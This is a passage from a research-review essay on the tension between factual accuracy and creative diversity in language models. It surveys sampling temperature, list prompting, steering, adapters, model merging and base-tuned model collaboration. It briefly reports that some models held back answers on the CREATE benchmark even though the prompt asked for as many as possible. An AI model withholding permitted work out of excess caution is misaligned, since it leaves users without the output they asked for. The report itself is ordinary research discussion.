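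The results count against the broad form of premise 4, but less strongly than they appear to in the table. The experiment measured creativity and not factual accuracy, so it relies on earlier work for the claim that these methods reduce hallucination. The programming measure also gives credit for unusual techniques in programs that don't work. Variety in word sequences is weak evidence of variety in plot, since post-training can make a model's phrasing more varied while its stories become more alike. The retrieval result is the least informative. The documents were mostly coding tutorials and reference material, while the problems were written as little stories, so the search often found nothing useful.

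The result for contrasting layers fits Glazer and colleagues' finding. Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its program would be creative, and the classifiers predicted best from the early layers. Contrasting layers subtracts an early layer's predictions, so it may remove some of what makes the output unusual. When Banerjee and colleagues instead strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall. A model can therefore become more inventive without writing fewer working programs, but its trivia answers might still become less accurate.

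*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) provides another test by comparing training methods. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on example answers and tuned copies of it with four preference methods: DPO, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each request.

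On requests unlike those in training, DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers and the untuned copy gave the least factual. By one measure of difference in meaning, every method except ORPO also reduced variety. Premise 4 predicts this pattern. But when the researchers combined three measures of variety, the methods scored about the same, so accuracy improved without a clear loss of variety. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased variety in every model, with no drop in factuality. Janiak and colleagues think this is because tuned models are overconfident, which limits how much temperature affects their answers.

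### Answers that must be both varied and true

Some tasks require variety and truth in the same answer, so a model can't treat them as separate jobs. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) asked four Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, trivia questions that each had at least three accepted answers. They asked each model every question 50 times. They also made the models answer from their intermediate layers, before the later layers had processed the text. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers, and creativity as the number of correct answers that differed in meaning.

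Invention and factual error both rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0, and both tended to be higher in larger models. An earlier layer was often a better compromise than the final one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, layer 8 of 32 gave the best balance on both sets of questions when creativity and accuracy had equal weight.

This shows a trade-off in sampling but is weak evidence of one in imagination. A model that guesses more widely will usually find more of the correct answers and more of the wrong ones. The creativity score can also count two names for the same thing as separate answers. For example, an automatic comparison of meanings might count "Kiel Canal" and "Nord-Ostsee-Kanal" twice, though they are the same waterway. The rise in error with temperature also conflicts with Janiak and colleagues' findings, perhaps because a trivia answer is either right or wrong, whereas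 their judge compared longer replies with a reference.

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), is closer to what people mean by creativity. For each of its 931 questions, a model must list as many connections as it can between two things. One question is what links the racing driver Sebastian Vettel to a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel drove for Scuderia Toro Rosso, as did Piquet's partner, Max Verstappen. A model scores well by finding many specific, distinct connections. A connection normally earns nothing if any of its links is false.

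In a separate analysis, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the share of links that had to be true. The models' creative scores fell steadily as the requirement rose, with the steepest drop between 50% and 70%. Some fall was inevitable because a stricter rule can only remove connections from a list that the model has already written. The curve shows how much of the creative score came from false links, but not that a model has to invent links to find interesting ones.

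The fact-checking also exaggerates the fall. In a sample of 346 links that one of the researchers checked by hand, the AI judge rejected 23% of the true ones. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass fewer than half of the three-link connections in which every link is true. The judge was especially unreliable on obscure people and facts, which unusual connections are likely to involve.

Comparisons between models show no consistent trade-off either. When the score ignored truth, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5, 18.7 to 15.4, but only 76% of its links were true, compared with 86% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, scoring 13.3 with 77% of its links true.

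Caution does hurt performance on this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest on the main benchmark, partly because it held back connections that might be false, even though the prompt asked for as many as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 also put much of its effort into checking and offered few connections. An assistant trained to answer only when it is sure will give fewer ideas, whether or not invention and error share a mechanism.

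### A theorem about validity and coverage

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, approach the conflict mathematically. They imagine a set $K$ of valid texts. The learner doesn't know $K$, but it has a list of candidates, possibly infinite, that includes it. It sees a growing sample $S$ of texts from $K$ and must then produce new ones. If $G$ is the set of texts it can produce, the two aims are

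$$\text{consistency: } G \subseteq K \setminus S, \qquad\qquad \text{breadth: } G \supseteq K \setminus S.$$

Consistency means that every text the learner can produce is valid and new. Breadth means that it can produce every valid text it hasn't yet seen. The probability of meeting each aim must approach 1 as the sample grows.

The theorem is that no learner of a very general kind can achieve both consistency and breadth for the many lists of candidates that are not identifiable in the limit, meaning that no method can reliably work out from valid examples alone which candidate is right. These learners include every model that writes one token at a time. Consistency without breadth is always achievable.

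An example with numbers in place of texts shows the difficulty. Suppose one candidate for $K$ is the set of all whole numbers, including the negatives. The other candidates are the set of whole numbers from −1 up, the set from −2 up, and so on. The learner has seen many examples, and the lowest is −40. If it now produces −41, it may be wrong, because the true set may stop at −40. If it never goes below the lowest number it has seen, it makes no mistakes, but it will miss infinitely many valid numbers if the true set has no lowest one. More examples don't help, because any finite sample fits both possibilities.

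Kalavasis and colleagues also consider two slightly weaker aims. The learner may miss a finite number of valid texts, or it may make errors as long as its output is closer to $K$ than to any other candidate. Neither aim is achievable for these lists if the learner's output must eventually stop changing. A follow-up paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), examines the role of this stability requirement.

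Negative examples, which are texts labelled as invalid, do help. In the number example, learning that −41 is invalid and −40 is valid settles the question. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such examples a learner can achieve both aims for any list of candidates in their setting. They suggest that post-training feedback could supply these examples, which would make it a remedy for the conflict as well as a possible cause. But a preference judgment is a poor negative example, because the rejected answer may be true and the preferred one false. A fact-checker's verdict or a failed test of a program would be closer to the kind of example the theorem assumes.

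The theorem gives less support to premise 4 than its subject suggests, because its standards are absolute. A model fails on consistency if it could ever produce one invalid text, even with a probability of one in a billion, and it fails on breadth if it can never produce some valid text. Users need much less. In the number example, a learner that produces only positive numbers never makes a mistake and never runs out of new numbers. Likewise, a user who wants twenty different bear stories doesn't need a model that could write every possible story.

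The theorem also assumes that a text is either valid or invalid, whatever the request. An invented seaside hotel is valid in a story but not in travel advice, so a fair application would have to define validity for each pair of request and answer. The theorem could still hold in that form, but the conflict would then be between covering all suitable answers and avoiding unsuitable ones, not between fiction and fact.

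### When the request can change the setting

Suppose Glazer and colleagues are right that a single internal direction affects both abilities. Let $s$ be the model's position along it. As $s$ rises, accuracy on factual questions, $A(s)$, falls and the quality of the model's fiction, $C(s)$, rises. If $s$ has to be the same for every request, a developer must give up some accuracy to get better stories. But if the model is at $s_1$ for factual requests and $s_2$ for creative ones, users get $A(s_1)$ and $C(s_2)$, and the shared direction doesn't prevent both from being high.

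If the less accurate model were steered with $\alpha = -2$ for trivia and $\alpha = +2$ for stories, it would answer 50.0% of the trivia questions correctly and score 0.083 for surprise, compared with 45.0% and 0.079 without steering. The same settings would raise the other model's accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% and its surprise score from 0.051 to 0.057. The gains in surprise are small and may be partly noise, since both models scored slightly below their unsteered level at $\alpha = +1.5$, but the trade-off in the table still exists only when the setting stays fixed.

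Prompts already move a model along the creativity direction to some extent. Glazer and colleagues constructed that direction from the difference between a model's states under two prompts, so changing the prompt was enough to produce the difference. They also mention framing in the context and routing requests to different parts of a model as possible ways around the trade-off. That fits poorly with their stronger claim that the trade-off is structural and not a result of how people prompt the model.

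There is still some evidence that a model's creative tendencies affect its factual answers. The trivia prompt asked for a single word or phrase, which clearly signals that the user wants a fact. Yet steering away from creativity raised accuracy by another 4 or 5 points, so the prompt alone had not gotten the best accuracy from either model.

The trade-off may also be harder to avoid when one answer has to be both inventive and accurate, like a historical novel or a list of research hypotheses. A model could in principle shift its balance between invention and accuracy from sentence to sentence, but Glazer and colleagues used the same steering for every word of an answer. CREATE comes closest to testing such requests, and the strongest models it tested found many connections that were both unusual and true.

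All this evidence is limited. Glazer and colleagues studied two small models, and the components they found may not have counterparts in the much larger models that most people use. Short trivia questions don't test for the errors that occur in long explanations, such as a correct date attached to the wrong event. The surprise score correlates with experts' judgments of creativity, but a story that jumps about for no reason could also score highly. More importantly for the bear stories, the score measures change within a single story, so it can't show how much the twenty stories differ from each other.

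Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a small model held at one setting, but unproven for larger models. It supports the conclusion that one assistant must sacrifice factual accuracy for fiction only if the assistant also can't change its setting to suit the request.

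## Steering one model with system prompts

The easiest way to make one assistant accurate for some requests and inventive for others is to tell it how to behave. The developer of a travel site can put "State only facts you are sure of, and say when you don't know" at the start of every conversation, while the developer of a story app can tell the same model to invent freely. Steerability is how much instructions like these change a model's output as intended.

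A system prompt can change the output of fixed weights because a language model calculates the probability of each word from all the text before it, including the system prompt. If $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ the request and $y$ an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, then

$$\pi(y \mid s, x) = \prod_i \pi(y_i \mid s, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Because $s$ appears in every factor, it can affect every word of the answer. Even text that users never see can affect the answer. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins, make tuned models' answers to open-ended requests more alike.

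Developers can adjust three things that are easy to confuse. The instruction describes the kind of answer the developer wants. The number of answers requested at once determines whether the model has its earlier answers as input when it writes the next one. Temperature changes how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities.

### What temperature can and cannot do

If $q(w)$ is the model's probability for the next word $w$, then at temperature $t$ the software uses

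$$q_t(w) = \frac{q(w)^{1/t}}{\sum_v q(v)^{1/t}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, so its answers to a repeated question agree, even when they are wrong.

Temperature is often described as a way to move a model between factual and creative writing, but the evidence that raising it causes more factual errors is mixed. Errors rose with temperature on He, Zhang and Cheng's trivia questions but not in Janiak and colleagues' longer replies. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) say that low temperatures give accurate but repetitive text and high ones give varied text with more errors. One of the two studies they cite for this trade-off, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven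 and colleagues, 2024), examined stories and didn't measure factual accuracy. It found that temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why lowering the temperature works better than raising it. They separate precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible text, from recall, the share of plausible text that the model covers. Lowering the temperature can improve precision, but raising it often reduces recall. At most points in a sentence only a few words are acceptable, yet the model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability. A higher temperature raises the probability of all the many unacceptable words.

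As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words. At each point, 100 of them are acceptable and share 99.9% of the probability equally, while the other 49,900 share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the unacceptable words' share rises to 7.4%, and the chance that a 30-word passage contains none of them falls from 97% to about 10%. Now suppose a single word decides the plot of the bear story, and the most likely plot has a probability of 95%. At 1.5, its probability is still 88%, so the stories become nonsense long before their plots become varied.

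Real models do better than this, partly because developers usually exclude the least likely words. But Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gacha Decoding* that extreme temperatures failed even with that protection. They restricted OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to its 10 or 20 most likely tokens and raised the temperature to 3 or 5. They then counted the effective number of different answers of at least roughly the usual quality. For creative writing, this number fell from 5.25 at a temperature of 1 to between 0.03 and 3.07. For everyday chat requests, it started at 2.41 and never rose above 3.46.

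Smaller increases in temperature can help. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scored text for originality and quality together and found that raising the temperature first increased the score and then lowered it. The best setting depended on the task, so no single temperature would suit everything an assistant writes. Geng and colleagues also note that users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 when the model reasons before answering.

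Verine and colleagues conclude that temperature is a useful control only for a model trained to cover a wide range of text. Such a model could be broad by default and more precise at a lower temperature. Preference tuning tends to produce a narrow model instead, and raising the temperature can't properly widen it.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose work on judges' preference for familiar text appears above, also proposed a way around the effects of that preference, called Verbalized Sampling. The system prompt tells the model to give five possible answers to each request, with a probability for each. It can also tell the model to choose only answers with a probability below 0.10. Their sample request is for a short story about a bear.

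Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it helps to change the request so that a typical reply contains more variety. A request for a joke about coffee typically gets one very familiar joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities gets a spread that should resemble the range the base model learned. They tested this by asking for US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages, though nobody can check the probability it states for a story about a bear in the same way.

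In their examples, a model asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, its stories were about a friend who emails that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

The table shows results for stories from three of the models. The first figure is the average difference in meaning between two stories, as a percentage. The figure in brackets is a quality score from another AI model.

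| Model | One story at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities | Repeated rounds of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (59.7) | 27.8 (54.9) | 29.2 (54.5) | 30.8 (58.9) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 (62.2) | 26.4 (59.8) | 32.4 (58.9) | 32.8 (62.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 (65.8) | 29.6 (66.2) | 34.6 (65.9) | 37.0 (68.0) |

In the last column, the model wrote five answers and was then asked for five more in the same conversation. This recovered most or all of the quality that GPT-4.1 and Claude lost when they wrote a single batch. Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased variety further, so users can adjust variety through the limit, which applies to whole answers, whereas temperature applies to single words.

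Later tests showed less benefit from asking the model to state probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers in one list. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often beat it, given a suitable list length and up to 512 answers per request. Albalak and colleagues found that it lowered quality on two GPT models, with a judge's score falling from 90.6 to 83.2 on one and from 89.7 to 85.2 on the other. The main benefit therefore seems to come from asking for several answers together, and the probabilities add a smaller gain in some settings.

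### What happens to factual accuracy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked the method on 300 SimpleQA questions. They asked for five answers to each question and graded the one the model gave the highest probability. Average accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 31.0% for direct questions. Some models did worse, such as Qwen3-235B, which fell from 41.6% to 38.1%, but there is no sign of a general decline.

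This check is less demanding than normal use because it grades only the model's best guess of the five answers. SimpleQA questions have a single correct answer, so if the five differ, at least four are wrong. An assistant that picked one of the five at random, as would be sensible for stories, would give many more wrong answers. The method is safe for facts only if the assistant also uses the top answer when a question is factual.

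Variety is useful for questions with many correct answers, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 40 requests such as "Name a US state". Direct requests produced only 10% of the correct answers on average, because the models kept repeating a few. Asking for a plain list produced 64%, and Verbalized Sampling produced 67%. Nearly all the direct answers were correct, compared with 96% under either of the other methods.

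### Can prompting undo narrowing?

These gains seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who concluded that developers can't fix the loss of variety at generation time alone. But they tested independent answers to the same request, not lists of alternatives. The two procedures draw on the model's probabilities differently. If $x$ is the original request and $x'$ asks for several different stories, the second story comes from

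$$\underbrace{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}_{\text{new conversation}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\pi(y_2 \mid x', y_1)}_{\text{next item in a list}}.$$

If the crab plot has a probability of 95% in a new conversation, twenty conversations will produce it about nineteen times. When a user asks for a list of different stories, the model can see the first crab story as it starts the second. A model that follows instructions well will then choose another plot, even one it would rarely have written first.

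The Tülu experiment supports this explanation. After DPO, the model produced less than a quarter of the base model's variety when asked directly for poems, but about two thirds with Verbalized Sampling. Most of the range was still in the weights, but direct requests rarely produced it. Karouzos and colleagues are right about a user who repeats the same request, but their conclusion is too broad if it covers every method that leaves the weights unchanged.

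Lists have a similar weakness. If thirty pupils each ask for five plots, they may all get much the same five, and if they all take the first, their stories will still be alike. Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, avoids this by making the random choices outside the model. The model first names the decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the first decision, and ordinary software picks one at random. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit the choice already made, and so on until it has a plan and can write the story.

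The method scored 7.1 times as high for variety as ordinary sampling when Claude Opus 4.8 gave 256 answers to each chat request. When the model picked from its own lists instead of letting software choose at random, the score on chat requests fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model tended to choose options near the middle. This fits *String Seed of Thought* (2025), which describes how models can often state a probability distribution accurately but can't draw from it.

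The method also kept its variety on three open models when they always chose the most likely word, whereas lists became much more repetitive. Variety between answers therefore doesn't require randomness in the model's choice of words. Among Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, those that followed instructions better also produced more variety with Gacha Decoding, even though their direct answers to chat requests were more alike. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of that name, says that existing methods rarely let a model produce variety on demand. Gacha Decoding is an exception, but it needs several steps for each answer and software outside the model to make the choices.

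### Saying what should vary

Asking a model for "different answers" works when the user wants a story about a bear, but poorly when the user wants the capital of Australia. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* therefore has the model first assign the request to one of eight categories, then adds an instruction on what may vary. For a mathematics problem, the instruction is that there is one correct answer and the model should reach it in different ways. For creative writing, the model should vary elements such as genre, point of view, theme and structure.

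The researchers tried this in two forms, with the model writing its answers either all in one reply or one after another in the same conversation. They compared both forms with general requests for diverse answers and with ordinary sampling at three temperatures. The main test used 344 requests and five models, with five answers to each request.

On questions with one correct answer, the general requests produced about two different answers on average. With the task-specific instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one. On mathematics problems, the specific instructions produced about two or three different methods, while the general requests did not produce different methods. On creative and other open-ended tasks, the specific instructions produced more functionally different answers than the general requests in all five models. Naming the category made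 no significant difference for tasks such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country" or a dice roll, where what could differ is already obvious.

In both forms of the method, the model can see its earlier answers, so its consistency on factual questions may come from repeating them. A user who asks in a new conversation might still get a different answer. The five matching answers could also all be wrong, although the paper reports that accuracy often stayed the same and sometimes improved.

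The paper also argues that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality is partly due to poor measurement. When the researchers measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model, more varied answers scored much worse. When they instead measured functional diversity and had AI judges grade each answer against a checklist written for that request, the quality gap was negligible for GPT-4o and small but more noticeable for the two open models.

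The argument is plausible, because a reward model that has learned judges' liking for familiar text will give an unusual story a lower score whether or not it is good. But this comparison changes both measures at once, so it doesn't show how much of the trade-off came from either. A checklist with a five-point scale may also miss a real decline, because a story can meet every requirement, such as having a bear, a beach and a proper ending, and still be duller than the one it replaced. The lower scores Albalak and colleagues found for Verbalized Sampling could reflect the same bias or a real loss, and only readers who compared whole sets of stories could tell which.

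### Training models to follow system messages

Steering depends on a model having learned to follow system prompts. In 2024 Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Janus on many system prompts, each describing what a particular user values in an answer. They wanted it to follow system prompts it had never seen. This kind of training puts some of the hidden context into the input, because each judgment is then about which answer is better for a user with stated preferences.

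In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) more recently tested how well models follow several instructions at once. They used 15 requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in capitals, and combined them in twos and threes. They describe written instructions as brittle, because rewording one without changing its meaning can change how the model behaves.

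Their alternative is a steering token, a learned vector that replaces a written instruction in the model's input. To make one, they recorded the model's word probabilities with the written instruction, then adjusted the vector until the same model gave similar probabilities with the vector instead. The model's weights stayed fixed. Steering tokens combined requirements more reliably than written instructions did, and using both worked better still. Accuracy also improved with model size, up to the largest model they compared, at 14 billion parameters.

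These results show that the wording of a system prompt can fail to bring out everything a model can do. They provide little evidence about factual and creative uses, though, because a program can check whether an answer is in Spanish, but not whether it has an original plot or admits ignorance at the right moment.

### Where steering falls short

Most people who ask for a bear story won't specify a genre or point of view, so the developer has to supply those instructions. But using a single system prompt for every request recreates the original problem. Telling the assistant to always give five varied answers encourages extra answers to questions that have only one, and telling it to be cautious may make its stories timid. The assistant must therefore work out what each request needs, as in the task-dependent method.

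The model will sometimes put a request in the wrong category. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* found that the commercial models it tested categorized about 85% of requests correctly, and the open ones only about 50%. Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings, because the paper took the correct category from the dataset each request came from. Treating a request for advice as an encyclopedia question may do little harm, but treating a question about a drug dose as creative writing could do a lot. No classifier can tell from the words alone which kind of answer the user wants to a request such as "Tell me about the founding of Rome", but an assistant could ask.

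Long conversations make it harder to tell which instruction applies. Suppose a user spends an hour writing a novel about the retreat from Moscow, then asks how many soldiers survived, for the historical note at the end. The instruction to invent is still in the system prompt, and the thousands of words of fiction in the conversation can influence the answer. Even short instructions can conflict. Radevski and colleagues point out that a request for German in title case conflicts with German's rule of capitalizing nouns. Their tests used separate questions, so they don't measure how well a model switches from fiction to fact late in a conversation.

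A developer may also think a system prompt has worked when it has changed only the style. The developer can't tell from one story, because the old prompt might have produced it too. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who write prompts professionally or for research said they needed to compare many outputs. One interviewee had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

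Automatic measures don't fully solve the problem, because they can exaggerate the changes that readers notice. Verbalized Sampling nearly doubled the measured difference in meaning between stories by DeepSeek-R1, from 24.8% to 49.0%. But when Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked people to compare the plots of the model's stories, on a smaller set of topics, the average rating rose only from 2.74 to 3.06 on a four-point scale. Asking for a plain list of stories scored 2.76, almost the same as asking for one story at a time. For jokes, where people compared setups and punchlines, the rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

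## Separate models for factual and creative work

A model variant is a version of a model tuned for one kind of use, either with its own weights or with weights added to a shared model. A developer could tune one variant for facts and another for fiction, so that the question about Australia's capital and the request for a bear story go to different variants.

The most expensive way to do this is to put two copies of a base model through separate post-training. A cheaper way is to freeze the shared model and train a small addition to it, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA). If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the variant uses

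$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, the addition holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

Developers can also build a variant without any training by merging, which means combining the weights of existing models into a new one. Or they can keep two models that take turns writing a single answer. A product with several variants needs a router, a program that reads each request and picks the model to answer it, unless the user chooses the variant.

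### What separation would fix

The main attraction of separate models is that each can have a clear standard. If judges know they are comparing answers for the factual model, the purpose of those answers is no longer hidden context. In the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model trained only on harmlessness did far better than the one trained on both criteria, but only when the request didn't reveal the criterion. Separation should therefore help less when the request already shows what the user wants.

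A developer can also set the KL penalty separately for each variant, with a low $\beta$ to remove errors like "Sydney" from the factual variant and a higher one to keep more of the good bear stories in the fiction variant. Because the variants share no trainable weights, training the fiction variant on stories can't make the factual variant worse at trivia. Each variant could also be adjusted separately along any internal direction that affects both invention and error.

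Even a separate fiction variant's writing will become less varied, like any other assistant's, if a developer trains it on ordinary preference judgments with a weak penalty.

### Tuning a variant for fiction

*Weaver* (2024) was an early attempt to build specialist writing models. Its developers asked professional writers and editors for principles suited to different kinds of writing. They paired good answers with altered versions and used DPO to train the model to prefer the originals. The principles for fiction included keeping the point of view consistent with the outline or earlier text, while those for marketing copy included accuracy, so even a model built for writing needed a factual standard for some of its work.

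Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the training objective. Ordinary DPO gives a preferred story no extra weight for being unusual. For each story in the training data, the researchers measured its deviation, or how much it differs from the other stories written for the same prompt. They then built this measure into DPO and a related method, ORPO, so that, as VentureBeat explains, rare but good stories count for more.

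Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, produced texts about as varied as a human-written set and close in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder reports that the method made texts 23% more diverse and lowered a quality score based on Reddit data by 5%. For the test prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the specially trained model's stories included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater. But such methods may not remove all repetition, since *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still had similar openings and emotional arcs.

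*PowerFlow* (2026) flattens a tuned model's distribution, so that less likely answers become more probable. The resulting models wrote more varied and better poems, jokes and stories than the tuned models they started from, and still followed instructions well.

Specialization can cost a model its ability to follow instructions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes training an adapter on creative writing, starting from a base model. The result doesn't behave like an assistant, so the developers have to put that behaviour back. They take the difference between the weights of the ordinary tuned model and those of its base model and add a share $s$ of it:

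$$\theta_{\text{story}} = \hat\theta_{\text{base}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{inst}} - \theta_{\text{base}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Here $\hat\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the base model after the creative training. At $s = 0$ the model has learned from the stories but not from any instructions, and at $s = 1$ it receives the full effect of ordinary post-training. That effect presumably includes some of the narrowing, so a developer can't assume the highest value of $s$ is best.

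### Joining the layers of two models

Merging models offers similar control without training. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (October 2026), Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka combined the lower layers of a tuned model, those nearest the input, with the higher layers of its base model. They hypothesized that the higher layers have more to do with variety in meaning and the lower ones with variety in wording. Moving the split one layer at a time gave them 31 merged models for LLaMA 2 and 27 for Qwen 2.5, both with about 7 billion parameters.

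The researchers gave each merged model 500 inputs from each of four tasks (translation, summaries, stories and dialogue) and generated ten outputs per input. Taking more layers from the base model generally brought the merged model's variety in meaning closer to the base model's. Almost every merged model had more variety in meaning than the tuned one. When the researchers reversed the order, putting the base model's layers at the bottom, variety in wording was lower for most of the splits, which is largely consistent with their hypothesis.

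To compare merging with temperature, they plotted the diversity and quality of every split and of every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. They then measured the area of all combinations that at least one point matches or beats, above a minimum set by the two original models. A larger area means better trade-offs between diversity and quality. The table gives the areas, in thousandths, with diversity measured as variety in meaning.

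| Model and task | Merged models | Tuned model at various temperatures | Base model at various temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA 2, summaries | 10.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.5 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Merging clearly beat raising or lowering the base model's temperature for LLaMA 2, but did no better for Qwen. The zeros are partly due to the set-up, because Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain prompts without the chat template that a tuned model is trained to use. The tuned Qwen model did worse than its base model on both tasks. On variety in wording, merging did better in all four rows.

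The larger weakness is that the researchers measured quality only for translation and summaries, where a user seldom wants ten versions that differ in meaning. They did not measure it for stories because a good story need not resemble a reference text. The study therefore shows that merged models tell more varied stories than tuned ones, but it does not show whether people would want to read them.

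### Two models writing one answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, left the base and tuned models unchanged and switched between them partway through an answer. They started from a contrast like the one in the Olmo 3 measurements. Out of ten answers to a chat request, Llama-3-8B's base model gave an average of 8.13 that differed in meaning, with an average quality score of 1.28. The tuned version averaged 2.58 distinct answers, with a quality score of 7.62.

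In their most successful version, a simple rule decides which model writes next. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it. Otherwise, the base model writes if its own most likely token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\max_w \pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid \text{text so far}) < \gamma.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2. After "Once upon a", the base model gives "time" a probability near 1, so the tuned model writes the next word. After "On the beach the bear met a", there may be no word with a probability of at least 20%, so the base model writes the next word. Raising $\gamma$ makes the base model write more of the text. In practice, the base model contributed most near the start of an answer, where a story's characters and setting haven't been decided yet.

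The method outperformed the best earlier training-free methods by 21.3% on the researchers' combined measure. On measures of meaning, it produced 40.5% of the best available trade-offs between diversity and quality, compared with 29.2% for the tuned model at various temperatures. The tuned model led on measures of wording, with 49.0% to the method's 24.9%. The researchers attribute that lead to long, poor text at high temperatures.

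Four expert annotators also compared the method with the tuned model alone. They judged the method's answers more creative for 79.6% of the *NoveltyBench* prompts and 61.8% of the real chat requests. They also rated their quality higher (4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on *NoveltyBench*), although a reward model had scored the two almost equally. The annotators agreed closely about quality but much less about variety.

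The pairing needs a base model. When Wang and colleagues instead combined two tuned models under the same rule, the area measuring their trade-offs fell from 0.474 to 0.014. This suggests that a developer would gain little variety by adding a second conventionally tuned assistant, which fits the finding that different companies' assistants write much alike.

The switching rule is risky for factual requests because a base model can spread its probability over many words for different reasons. In a story, the plot could go in several directions, but after "The treaty was signed in", the model probably hasn't learned the year, and the rule would let it pick one anyway. Wang and colleagues found more variety at similar accuracy on school mathematics problems, but those problems don't test remembered facts, and their paper describes the method as meant for open-ended writing, not high-stakes uses.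 At settings that favour variety, the method also tends to end answers too early.

### What companies have offered

Microsoft once offered something close to separate models for factual and creative work. In March 2023, its search assistant Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, let users choose between three modes. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, described them in posts collected in Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023). Creative was for new content and gave longer, more expressive answers. Precise was the most factual and minimized conjecture, and Balanced was for common tasks such as search. According to OnMSFT (2023), Parakhin said the modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" as well as different prompts. The modes were therefore at least partly different models, although nobody outside Microsoft could tell how much of the difference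 came from the prompts.

In November 2023, Search Engine Roundtable reported Parakhin's estimate that 60–70% of people used Balanced and about 15% used each of the specialist modes. Balanced was the default and the fastest mode, so the figures don't show that users disliked the others.

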